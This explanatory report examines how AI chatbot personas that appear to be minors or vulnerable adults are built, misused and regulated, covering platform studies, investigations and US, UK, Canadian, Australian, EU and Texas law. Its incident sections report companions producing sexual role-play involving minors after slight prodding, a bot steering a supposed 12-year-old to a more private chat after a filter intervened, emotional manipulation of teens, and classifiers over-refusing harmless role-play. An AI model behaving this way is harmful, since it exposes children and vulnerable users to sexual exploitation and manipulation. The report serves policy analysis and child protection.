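# How AI personas that appear to be minors or vulnerable people should be governed

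## What makes an AI persona seem young or vulnerable?

An AI persona is a character that an AI system plays in conversation. It has a name, a description and a manner of speech, and sometimes a picture and a voice. People talk to personas of film heroes, therapists, boyfriends, historical figures and younger brothers. Some personas are children or teenagers, and others are people who are easy to exploit, such as a captive or a person with a severe illness. Both kinds raise questions for criminal law and consumer regulation, and the companies that train and run chatbots must decide what the model should do when a user asks it to play such a character.

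Personas are the main attraction of companion apps, which offer ongoing, relationship-like conversation. The FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, defines a companion's persona as the "behavioral and communicative profile" that governs how it interacts with the user. Character.AI, one of the largest platforms, lets users write personas for themselves and for each other. It had over 20 million active users and 18 million personas, according to *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study so far of what those personas contain.

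### How a persona is made

Any AI persona runs on a general language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a JCOTS report for Virginia's legislature, explains that the fluent output is a product of statistics and that even a model's developers do not know in advance how it will answer a given message. The same model can write like a sea captain or a seven-year-old, and written instructions steer it towards one or the other.

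Four parties affect how young or vulnerable a persona seems: the developer that trains the model, the platform that runs the service, the creator who writes the persona and the user who talks to it. One company is often both developer and platform, and a user who writes a persona for private use is also its creator.

Training sets the limits that hold under every persona. Anthropic, for instance, trains its Claude models on a long statement of intended values, and Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, write that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". One rule, which thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, quotes, forbids the model to deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know, even while it plays another persona. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that takes in OpenAI's own rules and the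 instructions of developers and users. (By "developers" OpenAI means the businesses that build on its models, which are mostly platforms in the sense used here.)

Platforms decide what creators can specify about a persona. Inworld AI, a company that makes tools for game characters, gives creators a "Stage of Life" menu. According to its documentation, the choice affects a character's language, mannerisms and level of maturity. A creator can therefore make a persona sound younger without giving an age in its description. Platforms also supply the pictures and voices, filter what creators type, and choose who may see the finished persona.

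Creators on Character.AI make a persona by filling in a form, which, according to Kieserman and colleagues, requires only a name and a greeting. They can add a tagline, an image, a voice, a description of up to 500 characters and a "definition" of up to 32,000, which can set out a backstory and a way of talking. New personas are public by default. Lee and Joseph (2026), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, collected about three million personas and found that only 33% had a long description and 4% a definition. *Character Book*, the platform's own guide for creators, advertises a quick mode that takes less than a minute. Most personas are thus little more than a name and a greeting, and the model supplies the rest, including many of the cues to the character's age.

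The user then steers the conversation with every message. Users can also write a character for themselves to play, and many, including children, create AI characters. In *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026) read the self-introductions of 4,172 members of Character.AI's official Discord server, a group chat for its most enthusiastic users. Of the 2,110 who gave an age under 18, 59% had made at least one character. A rule about who may create a child persona therefore has to account for 14-year-olds who write about people their own age.

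Because control is split in this way, users disagree about who is to blame for an unwanted reply. Kieserman and colleagues also read 2,078 Reddit posts, in which some users blamed the platform, some blamed an inexperienced creator, and others asked the person complaining what they had typed to provoke the reply. Some creators put a disclaimer in the greeting to warn that they do not fully control what the character might say.

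### Stated age and apparent age

A persona's stated age is the age given in its description or dialogue. Its apparent age is the age a reasonable observer would assign it based on all its features, regardless of its stated age. A minor persona is one whose stated or apparent age is under 18.

An AI persona is a minor persona if either its stated age or its apparent age is that of a minor. Suppose a creator writes a forest elf for a family adventure game and gives his age as 300. The elf has just lost his first tooth, is proud that he can count to a hundred, and has to be home before dark. His picture and voice are those of a small boy. He is a minor persona because he appears to be about six. A 15-year-old chess prodigy who talks like a retired judge is also a minor persona because of the stated age.

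A persona's written instructions can also contradict each other, and models do not resolve these conflicts reliably. Kieserman and colleagues tested this with 90 copies of one Character.AI persona. In the first 40, they wrote an age of 21 in just one field, varying which field it was, and asked each copy how old it was. Thirty-nine answered correctly and one declined, which showed that every field reaches the model. The other 50 copies had different ages in different fields, such as 21 in one and 61 in another. No field consistently determined the answer, and as the number of contradictory ages grew, the persona became more likely to give an age that appeared in none of them. An age of 21 in one field is therefore weak evidence of how old the character will claim to be, and even weaker evidence of how old it will seem.

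AI personas often have no stated age. Kieserman and colleagues collected 5.76 million personas between April and August 2025 and drew two samples, the 1,468 most popular in English and 1,000 chosen at random. They used a language model to extract the stated ages, after checking its answers against human ones on 149 personas. Only 23% of the popular personas and 16% of the random ones gave an age. The table below shows the ages for those that did. Its columns add up to more than 100% because one chatbot can hold several characters.

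| Stated age | Popular personas that give an age (344) | Random personas that give an age (157) |
|---|---|---|
| Over 25 | 37% | 34% |
| 18–25 | 44% | 38% |
| 13–17 | 21% | 28% |
| Under 13 | 4% | 4% |

Personas with a stated age of 13 to 17 thus make up between 4% and 5% of each whole sample. (The paper's discussion refers to an "overwhelming majority" of underage-coded characters, but its own counts contradict this.) The true share of minor personas must be higher than that, but the counts don't show how much higher. A fifth of the popular personas were set in a school or other educational context, and in Lee and Joseph's collection the most popular romantic theme was a shy, mostly innocent crush at school. A greeting set in a high-school corridor can suggest an age without stating one. Many personas also come from existing fiction (39% of the popular sample and 57% of the random one).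 Readers who know the series know the character's age, but the extraction deliberately ignored outside knowledge. It also took stated ages literally. Its instructions include the example of a man who is 1,000 but looks 20, and give 1,000 as the correct answer. This does no harm when both ages are adult, but the same rule would count the elf as 300, however young it looks.

Judging apparent age is harder than extracting a numerical age, and the methods for doing it are sometimes wrong. Some chatbots have no single age to judge. Young creators in Blake and colleagues' study put a whole cast of characters in one chat window, such as a summer camp or a troupe of travelling actors, where a child may appear alongside an adult.

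### What users of Character.AI make

Kieserman and colleagues found two main uses of AI characters. In intimate role-play, the user has a romantic, sexual or otherwise emotionally close relationship with the character. In narrative exploration, the user and the model write a story together, often set in an existing fictional world. The two uses overlap. Descriptions that set up an intimate relationship, such as a marriage or a secret crush, made up 63% of the popular sample and 51% of the random one.

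The typical partner in this role-play is a young adult man. Of the popular personas that indicate a gender, 87% include a man, and 18–25 is the most common age band. This finding needs some care because it combines a count of relationships in the whole sample with a count of ages in less than a quarter of it. It still suggests that the platform is not mainly a place for sexual role-play with children, although some descriptions did set up intimacy between an adult and a minor.

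A persona's description records what its creator wanted, but conversations can depart from it. Some Reddit users in the study complained that characters turned flirtatious during parent-child scenes that the users had meant to be wholesome. The samples also leave out private personas, which creators would presumably use for anything they wanted to hide. The samples date from before November 2025, when Character.AI stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended chats, so some of the teenage personas were probably there because teenagers wanted company of their own age.

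### Two meanings of vulnerability

A vulnerable persona is one that its creator presents as easily exploited or in need of care, for example because it is disabled, captive, ill or distressed.

One concern is what the user does to the character. A captive, or an adult with a severe intellectual disability, could not freely refuse someone who meant them harm, so a scene that exploits such a character depicts abuse whatever the character's age. Because no actual person suffers in the scene, the concern is about the content itself and what it might encourage.

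The other concern is that a persona that is lonely, ill or afraid of being left can lead users to stay longer or feel guilty about leaving. Lee and Joseph describe earlier research on Replika, a companion app whose characters sometimes expressed worries of their own. Some users took this as a sign of a balanced relationship, while others found their troubled companion a stressful new responsibility. Nobody in those conversations wanted to exploit anyone, and any harm was to the user.

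A persona can raise concerns about both youth and vulnerability, or about neither. The labelling instructions in Kieserman and colleagues' study give the example of a six-month-old daughter who is "very affectionate and needy". She is a minor and depends wholly on the user, which is her purpose in a game of playing house.

Most popular personas on Character.AI are not vulnerable in either sense. Typical ones are crime bosses, celebrity employers and class bullies, and the user's character is more often weaker than stronger. Lee and Joseph had two annotators, who did not know the purpose of the task, judge 300 greetings each. They marked the user as less powerful than the other characters in 42.8% of their judgements and as more powerful in 16.8%. Rules for vulnerable personas would not cover most of these characters, so the risk that domineering characters pose to users needs separate treatment.

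### The user's age and the persona's age

Adults and minors both use chatbots, and both can meet adult or minor personas. The main worry differs in each combination.

| | Adult persona | Minor persona |
|---|---|---|
| **Adult user** | The user becomes dependent or delusional, or comes to harm in a crisis | Sexual content about a child, and possible rehearsal of abuse |
| **Minor user** | Sexual content or manipulation reaches a child | A romance between peers turns sexual, so that a child receives sexual content about a child |

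Public debate has mostly been about the bottom row. JCOTS counted nearly 100 chatbot bills in US state legislatures in 2026, and 16 states had passed at least one by the end of July. The new laws overwhelmingly address emotional and relational risks to users, and ten contain specific provisions for minors. When the FTC demanded information from seven companies in September 2025, it focused "in particular" on how chatbots affect children. Its orders also asked how the companies develop and approve characters, "whether company- or user-created", but this was one item in a long list. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* likewise sets out how a model should treat teenage users.

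There are good reasons to focus on young users. *The Rise of AI Companions*, a policy brief from the Toronto children's hospital SickKids, cites research in which children were less likely to challenge an AI system's answers than a person's, and notes that adolescents are especially sensitive to social feedback. But age assurance, which means estimating or verifying a user's age, can keep a 13-year-old away from a persona without stopping an adult from asking the same persona for sexual content. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors did nothing to change what adults could ask. Age assurance is also often weak. Hwb, the Welsh Government's education site, warns that Character.AI asks users for a date of birth and that they can easily enter a false one.

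Starting from the persona means considering the right-hand column first. There, sexual content about a child is a concern whoever the user is, and the user's age then adds to that concern or changes its nature.

### Uses, and three ways to respond

People want young or vulnerable personas for very different purposes. The most controversial are romance and sex. Others include friendship and fiction, which has always had child characters. Professionals practise difficult conversations with personas that stand in for a child or a patient. Police and researchers use personas that pose as children to see how adults, or other AI systems, behave towards them. For example, *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (2026) tested companions for four age groups, from early childhood to early adulthood, by having them talk to simulated users with high, moderate or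 low vulnerability.

A model asked to play such a persona has three broad options. It can refuse to play the persona or to continue the scene. It can redirect the conversation to an acceptable form, such as narration, information or support. Or it can maintain the persona, with or without limits on content.

A woman might ask a chatbot to play her eight-year-old nephew so that she can practise telling him that his dog has died. The model could maintain the persona and answer as the boy, or it could redirect by dropping his voice and suggesting wording or explaining how children of that age understand death. Refusing would be an over-refusal, which means declining a harmless or useful request. Automated systems do misjudge innocent play. For example, Blake and colleagues report that in a study of how people use Anthropic's models, the company's classifiers often mislabelled games of Dungeons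 & Dragons as harmful content. Yet if the woman's next message turned the scene sexual, a check on the persona alone would miss the change, because the nephew's name, age and description would stay the same.

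## What incidents have prompted calls for rules?

Public concern about personas that appear to be minors comes largely from investigations that journalists, charities, a research company and the Brazilian government carried out between late 2024 and early 2026. Some investigators counted personas whose descriptions advertised sexual content about a child. Others found illegal pictures, or chatted with a persona to see how it would reply. These are different kinds of evidence, because a persona's replies may not match its description.

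### The largest count

The largest count is in *Character Flaws* (López G., Siegel and McAweeney, 2025), from Graphika, a company that studies online communities. It found over 10,000 personas whose labels presented them as sexualised minors or offered sexual role-play involving minors. The researchers searched for harmful personas on five of the most visited platforms, including Character.AI, using terms suited to each, and counted only those active on 31 January 2025.

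Almost all of the personas Graphika counted were on a single site where people share character cards. A card is a written description of a persona, and users can download many of the cards and run them with their own model. The site had 7,140 cards labelled as sexualised girls and around 4,000 labelled as underage characters in abuse scenarios. Some cards may have carried both labels, so the total could be as low as 7,140. Graphika assumes in its headline figure that the overlap is small. The other four platforms had over 100.

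The keyword search found about a hundred personas, a tiny number beside the 18 million on Character.AI alone. It missed an unknown number of others because it finds only what creators label openly, and Graphika also found creators who disguise a character's age to avoid moderators. The count can't be turned into a share of all personas either, because the researchers looked for the worst cases rather than drawing a sample.

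The personas had stated ages as low as five. Many were portrayed as members of the user's family, and some scenarios took place in invented worlds where the law permits abuse. A few personas depicted real people. Some creators claimed their cards worked with commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Graphika's researchers did not chat with any of the sexualised child personas, so we can't tell from their count whether those models would have complied or refused.

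It also doesn't show how many people used the personas. The cards that Graphika reproduced from the main site showed between 20,000 and 109,000 chats each, and one scenario on another platform had 4.5 million. But one person can start many chats, and the researchers presumably chose these cards as striking examples. Thousands of others may have had hardly any visitors.

Graphika also studied the people who make such characters, mainly through the 20,000 most popular posts in each of eight Reddit forums. Members broadly agreed that under-18s should stay off platforms with explicit content, but they agreed much less about sexualised child personas. Some thought these went too far, while contributors to an anonymous message board showed little concern. Creators ranged from people who could run and modify their own models to novices who asked strangers for help.

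Daniel Siegel, who co-wrote the report, did not think most of the companies meant harm. In CyberScoop's *Anorexia coaches, self-harm buddies and sexualized minors*, he said that many were small startups still working out how to deal with abuse, and that their moderation and their incentive to moderate varied widely. That explanation fits a general platform with a few such personas among millions better than it fits a site with thousands of them under explicit labels.

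eSafety, Australia's online-safety regulator, has since asked AI companion providers how they were protecting children. The card-sharing site responded by withdrawing its service from Australia, but it remained available elsewhere. Other providers promised improvements, such as better age assurance and limits on open-ended chat. Most of these improvements concern the user's age.

### Abuse images on a chatbot site

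The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and has it taken down. Its *‘Disturbing’ AI-generated child sexual abuse images found on hidden chatbot website* (2025) describes the first case in which its analysts linked AI-generated abuse images to chatbots.

A member of the public had reported the site. When analysts first looked, they saw mostly cartoon-style pictures, none of which they could act on. Later they followed a link from a popular social media platform to the same web address and found photorealistic images of child abuse. They concluded that the site had two versions and showed the illegal one only to visitors who arrived by a particular route. An inspector who typed in the address might have seen an ordinary adult chatbot service.

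On the hidden version, visitors chose a persona from a preview page, and the abuse images appeared with it. Visitors could then generate more, but the analysts did not. The site's operators had made some of the personas, and users had made others. The image files' metadata still contained the prompts used to make them, and after reading these the analysts had no doubt that whoever wrote them wanted images of child abuse.

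The IWF acted on 17 reports from the site between 1 June and 7 August 2025. It placed 94% of the imagery in Category C, the least severe of the UK's three categories. These images showed nudity and sexual posing. Most of the children appeared to be 11 to 13 years old, and one report involved a child aged 7 to 10.

Seventeen reports from one site are little evidence of how common such sites are. They made up a small part of the charity's work on AI imagery, which covered 210 webpages in the first half of 2025. But the evidence is firmer than Graphika's, because analysts looked at the material itself, judged it against the criminal law and had proof of what its makers intended. The site's chats also simulated the abuse of children, but the IWF could get only the pictures removed.

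The charity passed its findings to the police and cited the case in urging Parliament to pass a planned offence covering AI models built to make CSAM. It also wanted AI regulation to require protections from the design stage. The NSPCC, a children's charity, called for a statutory duty of care on AI developers. Hardy (2025), in *AI chatbots and child sexual abuse*, describes an earlier meeting she chaired that July, at which experts discussed whether the UK's Online Safety Act could deal with chatbots.

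### Brazil's notice to Meta

The Brazilian case involved Meta, a mainstream company whose AI Studio lets people make their own chatbots for Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp. On 23 July 2025 the Brazilian news outlet Núcleo reported that some of these bots simulated sexualised children. The president's communications office asked government lawyers to investigate. According to PPC Land's *Brazil takes legal action against Meta over AI chatbots targeting children*, the authorities tested three bots, found that all of them engaged in sexual conversation while simulating a child, and kept screenshots as evidence.

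Brazil's Attorney General's Office sent Meta a formal notice on 15 August, though some outlets dated it to 18 August, when the government published the details. The office told Meta to remove bots that used childlike language in sexual contexts, including the three it had tested, and gave the company 72 hours to explain how it kept children and teenagers away from sexual content. Brasil de Fato's *Brazil demands Meta take down AI bots simulating sexual chats with minors* reports that the lawyers were especially worried about users aged 13 to 17, whom Meta allowed on its platforms without an effective filter to protect them.

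The case against the bots seems to have depended on their apparent age. According to the government, their names, appearance and way of talking made them childlike. Their creators could easily have avoided a rule that covered only stated ages.

The notice carried no penalty, but it reminded Meta of a recent Supreme Court ruling that platforms can be liable if they fail to remove illegal content promptly after being notified. After such a notice, Meta could no longer claim not to know about the bots.

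Meta responded publicly after the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a human-rights organisation, asked it to comment. The Centre's *Meta's response on Brazil's demand to remove AI chatbots* quotes the company as saying, "We don't allow AIs to present as under 18". Meta added that it removes violating bots when it identifies them. As written, this rule is stricter than Brazil's demand, since it would exclude a child character in a bedtime story as well as a sexualised one. However, the three bots were publicly available until journalists and government lawyers found them.

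PPC Land found no public confirmation that Meta had complied by the deadline, and Digital Policy Alert's *Brazil* entry on the case lists no step after the notice.

### Conversations with companion apps

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, talked to AI companions directly. Torney (2025), in *Testimony of Robbie Torney*, told a US Senate committee that the non-profit had worked with a Stanford laboratory for mental health innovation and used accounts modelled on teenagers.

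Most of the resulting findings concern what companions do to young users, but one concerns the age of the character. Common Sense Media's *Social AI Companions* reports that some companions were willing to take part in sexual role-play describing underage boys. They hesitated several times first, but gave in after "very minimal prodding" from testers. A test that stopped at the first reply would have missed this failure. Common Sense Media says only that "some" companions behaved like this, so the finding doesn't show how common the failure is.

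A similar complaint concerned Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which added animated companions in 2025. One was a flirtatious young woman drawn in anime style. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, tested the companion. Its *OpenAI, xAI, and MetaAI Must Restrict Minors from AI Chatbots* (2025) says that the companion described itself as a child in a sexual conversation.

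NCOSE gave no transcript, but its description of the test in *The Danger of Grok's New AI Companions*, "getting the bot to describe itself as a young child", suggests that the tester steered the conversation. A persona that becomes a child when a user pushes for it is still a serious failure, but the remedy differs from that for a persona that does so unprompted. The first requires the model to detect what the user is doing, while the second is probably the fault of the persona's instructions or the model's training.

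NCOSE also complained that the character looked very young. Cartoons of this kind often give adults large eyes and small faces, so observers could reasonably disagree about her apparent age from the picture alone, but not once she calls herself a child.

The group started a petition asking xAI to remove the companion's sexual features. X, the social network that hosts Grok, did not respond when The Christian Post asked about the complaint for its article *X's kid-friendly app raises doubts after pornified AI chatbot*. The British radio station LBC ran its own test, in which a journalist told the companion that they were underage. The companion remembered this and kept flirting. A child-safety setting blocked access to the companion, but only if someone had switched it on.

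Common Sense Media (2026) found continuing problems when it tested Grok in January 2026 with accounts representing ages 13 to 17. It rated Grok's overall risk "unacceptable" and reported, among other failures, that Grok's companions engaged in erotic role-play with teenage users.

The remedies these groups proposed apply to young users and would not limit what adults can request. Common Sense Media wants nobody under 18 to use AI social companions. NCOSE asked OpenAI, xAI and Meta to follow Character.AI in barring minors from open-ended chats.

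### Personas of real children

Some personas that appear to be minors imitate real people, who can be harmed in ways that an invented character cannot. In February 2025 the journalist James O'Donnell found a companion site hosting sexually charged conversations with bots that resembled well-known actresses in their teenage roles. O'Donnell (2025) writes that the bots offered to send suggestive photographs, and that some dismissed age-of-consent laws as arbitrary. The company said it had filters to stop people creating underage characters. It removed the bots he had asked about, but others remained.

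That August, Reuters reported in *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* that Meta had let users publish chatbots of child celebrities, including a 16-year-old film actor. When a tester asked this bot for a picture of the actor at the beach, it produced a lifelike shirtless image of him and commented on his looks. A Meta spokesman said the company's tools should not have made any pictures of child celebrities. Meta deleted about a dozen of the celebrity bots shortly before the article appeared and declined to say why.

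The problem came from the combination of a real child, a flirtatious manner and an image generator. The request for a beach picture was not overtly sexual, so a filter that looked only for sexual words would probably have let it through. The persona's description might also have been harmless.

Reuters' story mostly concerned adult stars, and much of the reaction was about their right to control the use of their names and faces. The OECD's *Meta's AI Chatbots Impersonate Celebrities and Generate Sexualized Content Without Consent* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, also describes the harm in terms of likeness, privacy and reputation. Those rights also protect a famous 16-year-old, but they don't apply to personas of fictional children.

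In October 2024 The Telegraph found user-made chatbots on Character.AI that imitated two dead British teenagers, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey. Molly took her own life at 14 after seeing large amounts of material about suicide and self-harm online. Brianna was 16 when two other teenagers murdered her. The charity that Molly's family founded condemned the bots as a failure of moderation, and Character.AI deleted the bots after learning of them. The following month Ofcom, the UK's online-safety regulator, mentioned the case in an open letter explaining how the law applied to chatbots.

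These personas were cruel even without sexual content. A bereaved parent could come across a stranger's chatbot answering questions as their dead child. Searches like Graphika's would have missed these bots, and a system that estimates apparent age would detect a teenager but not which real teenager the bot imitated. To prevent such cases, a platform needs a rule about imitating real people as well as any rule about age. It also needs a way for families to report a bot, since moderators will recognise a name from the national news but not the name of a child whose death only a local paper covered.

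### Adults presented as vulnerable

Far fewer reports concern vulnerable adult personas, and the clearest involve pictures and videos more than conversation. 404 Media's *People Are Using AI to Create Influencers With Down Syndrome* describes a network of Instagram accounts that took real women's videos and used AI to change the women's faces so they appeared to have Down syndrome. The accounts then sent viewers to pages selling sexual content. The reporters linked the accounts to each other through shared biographies and videos.

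Other accounts used the same idea to sell ordinary goods, appealing to sympathy rather than to sexual interest as the Instagram accounts had. In AFP's *AI-generated videos use Down syndrome to make sales*, Jeremy Carrasco, who co-founded an AI research firm, said there were countless videos of this kind and that the same accounts had tried to sell identical products with elderly characters. Sellers also moved on to other conditions. 404 Media's *Two Heads, Three Boobs* mentions AI-generated influencers with dwarfism among several later trends.

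These influencers are personas in a loose sense, since they have a name, a face and a biography, but the reporters don't describe anyone talking to a model playing them. They are also not minors, and adults with Down syndrome have sexual lives like anyone else. The objection is that the sellers used disability as a selling point, deceived their customers and stole the work of the women in the original videos. Existing rules on impersonation, fraud and labelling cover some of this. They don't settle whether a chatbot should play an adult with a severe intellectual disability in a sexual scene, and none of these incidents tested that question.

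Reuters' investigation of Meta found a case closer to role-play. An employee working on Meta's AI products had made several public chatbots, one of which offered to cast the user as an 18-year-old peasant sold into sexual slavery. The character's stated age was barely adult, and a check on the model's persona would have missed the character because the user was playing it. Meta said the employee's bots were product tests, and it removed them after Reuters began trying them out. The bots' counters showed more than 10 million interactions in total, but Reuters does not give a figure for the slavery role-play bot alone.

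Sometimes the user is vulnerable. Earlier that month, Reuters had reported the death of a 76-year-old man with cognitive difficulties. A Meta chatbot had asked him to come and see it in New York, and he had a fatal fall on the journey. The chatbot's persona was neither childlike nor helpless.

### Adult personas and young users

Much of the public alarm about chatbots concerns adult personas that harm children, and several families have sued over such cases. The most detailed test is *Darling, Please Come Back Soon*, which ParentsTogether Action carried out in 2025 with Heat Initiative, another child-safety group. Adult researchers posed as five children aged 12 to 15 and spent 50 hours talking to 50 Character.AI bots. They recorded 669 harmful interactions, or about one every four and a half minutes.

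| Type of harm | Interactions |
|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 |
| Violence, harm to self and harm to others | 98 |
| Mental health risks | 58 |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 |

Each interaction is a single reply from a bot, so one long scene could add many to the total. The researchers chose popular bots that would appeal to each fictional child and chatted with each bot for 15 minutes. They then dropped 24 bots that gave dull or repetitive answers and held longer conversations with the other 26. About three-quarters of the 50 hours therefore went to the liveliest half of the bots. In some conversations the researchers raised sensitive subjects themselves. The total is good evidence that a child could encounter serious harm on the platform, but it is not an estimate of what an average child would encounter in an average hour.

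The test was also more thorough than most of the others. Each account gave a child's age, and the researchers stated it again within the first five minutes of the opening chat. ParentsTogether Action published full transcripts, so readers can check how much the researchers encouraged a bot. The transcripts also show that the platform's filter blocked some sexual messages but the conversation then continued. One bot responded to the blocking by urging a supposed 12-year-old to move to a more private chat.

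All of the grooming conversations involved adult personas, including a teacher, a stepsister and a 21-year-old artist, so a ban on minor personas would have prevented none of them. The researchers also noticed that searches for a little boy or a little girl brought up bots with children's names, pictures and voices. They worried that adults might use these bots to practise grooming, but did not test how the bots would respond to an adult and left the question for later research.

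## When is sexual content about a fictional child illegal?

Whether an adult who starts a sexual conversation with one of those child-named bots breaks the law depends on the country. In Canada and Australia, the words alone could be criminal. In the United Kingdom, the conversation would probably be legal, but the user could go to prison for keeping a picture the bot sent during it. That is why the IWF could get only the pictures removed from the chatbot site it investigated.

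The medium matters because these laws began with photographs. A photograph of abuse records a crime against a real child, and every new copy adds to the harm. A story or drawing can be made without involving a child, so legislators need another reason to ban it. Governments have argued that such material encourages abuse, that offenders use it to groom children, and that it offends public morals. They have also argued that artificial photographs waste police time because officers search for children who do not exist. That last argument is strong for photorealistic images but has little force for typed conversations.

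The table shows the law in late 2026 on material that involves no real child. The last column covers films and photographs of real adults.

| | Text | Drawing | Photorealistic image | Adult acting as a child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States (federal law)** | Illegal to distribute if obscene | Illegal to make or distribute if obscene; one appeals court protects possession at home | Same as for drawings | Legal unless obscene |
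| **Texas** | As federal law; also, nobody may intentionally supply an AI system that has sexual text conversations while imitating a child | Illegal to possess or promote if obscene | Illegal to possess or promote if obscene | Legal unless obscene |
| **United Kingdom** | No specific offence for fiction; general obscenity law can apply | Illegal to possess if pornographic and obscene | Illegal to make, share or possess | Illegal to possess or publish once a 2026 offence takes effect, if the role is under 16 |
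| **Canada** | Illegal if it mainly describes, for a sexual purpose, unlawful sex with a minor | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal if the film depicts the adult as under 18 |
| **Australia** | Illegal if reasonable people would find it offensive | Same test | Same test | Same test, if the adult appears to be a child |
| **European Union** | Left to member states | Covered only if realistic | Covered | Covered, but member states may exempt adult performers |

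Many of these entries depend on a judgement about the particular work, and most of the laws have exceptions. The UK row mainly describes the law in England and Wales.

### The United States

The First Amendment protects most speech from government restriction, including fiction about repugnant subjects, but it does not protect sexual material made with real children. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court let states ban such material even when it was not obscene, because making it harmed children and selling it paid for more abuse.

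In 1996, Congress extended the ban to any image that "is, or appears to be" of a minor in sexually explicit conduct, including computer-generated pictures. The Supreme Court struck down the extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The justices reasoned that *Ferber* was about how the material was made, and that making a virtual image does not involve abusing a child. They found only a "remote connection" between such images and later abuse.

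*Ashcroft* did not make every virtual image legal, because the First Amendment does not protect obscenity either. Under the test from *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene if it meets three conditions:

- The average person, applying community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest.
- It depicts or describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way.
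- As a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

This test is easier to apply to a book or a film than to a chat. Someone might have a months-long conversation with a persona about school and football that includes one sexual scene. It is unclear whether the "work" would be the scene, the whole conversation or the persona.

In 2003 Congress passed a narrower law, 18 U.S.C. 1466A, which covers obscene images of minors. It applies to drawings and computer-generated pictures as well as photographs, and prosecutors don't have to prove that the child exists. It does not cover words, but older federal obscenity laws do, though prosecutions over words alone are rare. The Supreme Court held in *Kaplan v. California* (1973) that a book without pictures can be obscene, and in *United States v. Whorley* (2008) an appeals court upheld convictions for receiving obscene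 emails about children.

The newest dispute is about pictures that people generate for themselves. Prosecutors accuse Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, of using the image generator Stable Diffusion to make obscene pictures of children. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing the pictures, and with transferring some to someone under 16. They concede that the pictures show no real child. On 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, agreed with the trial judge that the possession charge was unconstitutional.

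The opinion reproduced in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) depends on two older cases. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) protects people who possess obscene material in their own homes. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) removes that protection when the material shows real children, because the state is then protecting the victims. The judges had to decide which case applied to obscene pictures of children who do not exist.

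The government gave four reasons to follow *Osborne*: offenders could use the pictures to groom children, looking at them could make abuse seem normal, a ban would shrink the market for real abuse images, and investigators increasingly cannot tell generated pictures from real ones. The judges replied that the Supreme Court had rejected all four arguments in *Ashcroft* in 2002, and that they had no power to overrule it. *Ashcroft* left room for a ban if the government could show a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and abuse, but the judges thought the government had only repeated its old arguments.

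The decision is narrow. The other three charges stand, and the government had conceded that its possession charge relied solely on what Anderegg kept at home. *Stanley* does not give anyone a right to receive obscene material from someone else. Hall Approved's *United States v. Eddie Seaton* reproduces a ruling from another appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, in the case of a man convicted by a jury of receiving obscene anime images. He argued that the children were fictional, and the court answered that the First Amendment does not protect obscene images, whether the children are real or fictional. Someone who gets such a picture from a companion app has received it from a company over the internet, so *Anderegg* would probably not help them much.

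The Supreme Court noted in 2002 that sexual pictures made by altering a photograph of a real child affect the interests of real children, and it left the ban on them in place. A persona with the face of a real 16-year-old actor therefore carries much greater legal risk than an invented one.

Two of the three judges in *Anderegg* said they would welcome guidance from the Supreme Court because generated images have become so realistic. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also wants the Court to clarify the law. New guidance on realistic images might not change the law on text, because a chatbot's messages can't be mistaken for a photograph of a crime.

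### What the Texas law covers

Texas has the only law in the table written specifically for chatbots that play children. Section 552.057 of its Business and Commerce Code took effect on 1 January 2026. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) forbids anyone to "intentionally develop or distribute" an AI system that has sexual conversations in text "while impersonating or imitating a child younger than 18 years of age". The rule is civil, so breaking it carries a financial penalty rather than a prison sentence.

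The rule applies to people who develop or distribute a system, not to the user who asks for the scene. It is less clear whether the rule covers someone who creates a bot by filling in a platform's form. That person has arguably written a description rather than developed an AI system, though a court might treat the finished bot as one. Nearby sections apply to people who "develop or deploy" AI, but this one does not mention deployment, so a business that runs someone else's model on its own website might argue that it distributes nothing.

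The rule covers only "text-based" conversations, so a companion that only speaks aloud may fall outside it. The conversation must also simulate or describe sexual conduct, which the state's Penal Code defines as a list of sexual acts and kinds of nudity, so a story about two 16-year-olds that stops at a kiss should also fall outside the rule.

"Impersonating or imitating" fits role-play better than storytelling. A chatbot that answers in the voice of a 15-year-old is imitating one, but a chatbot that narrates a novel about the same character in the third person probably is not, even if the events are identical. The section gives no test of age, but a system can imitate a child through its manner alone, so a bot that talks like a six-year-old would presumably count even if its description gave its age as 300.

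The hardest word to interpret is "intentionally". On the more natural reading, a company must intend its chatbot to have sexual conversations as a child, as well as intend to release it. If intending the release were enough, a company would break the law whenever its model turned out to hold such conversations, even if nobody there wanted it to. A business that designed and sold a persona for this purpose would clearly break the rule, but the developer of a general model would not if a user had talked the model into the scene against the developer's policy.

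The drafting history supports the second interpretation. A House amendment from the bill's third reading, published by the Texas Legislature, would have covered any system "capable of engaging" in such a conversation. Nearly every general language model is capable of this, because a model that can write a teenager's dialogue and a love scene can combine them. Only the word "intentionally" would have kept an ordinary developer from violating the law. The final law instead covers a system that "engages in" these conversations. *Texas 89th Legislature* (Gollwitzer, 2025), a law-firm summary, still uses the discarded wording to describe the Act as passed.

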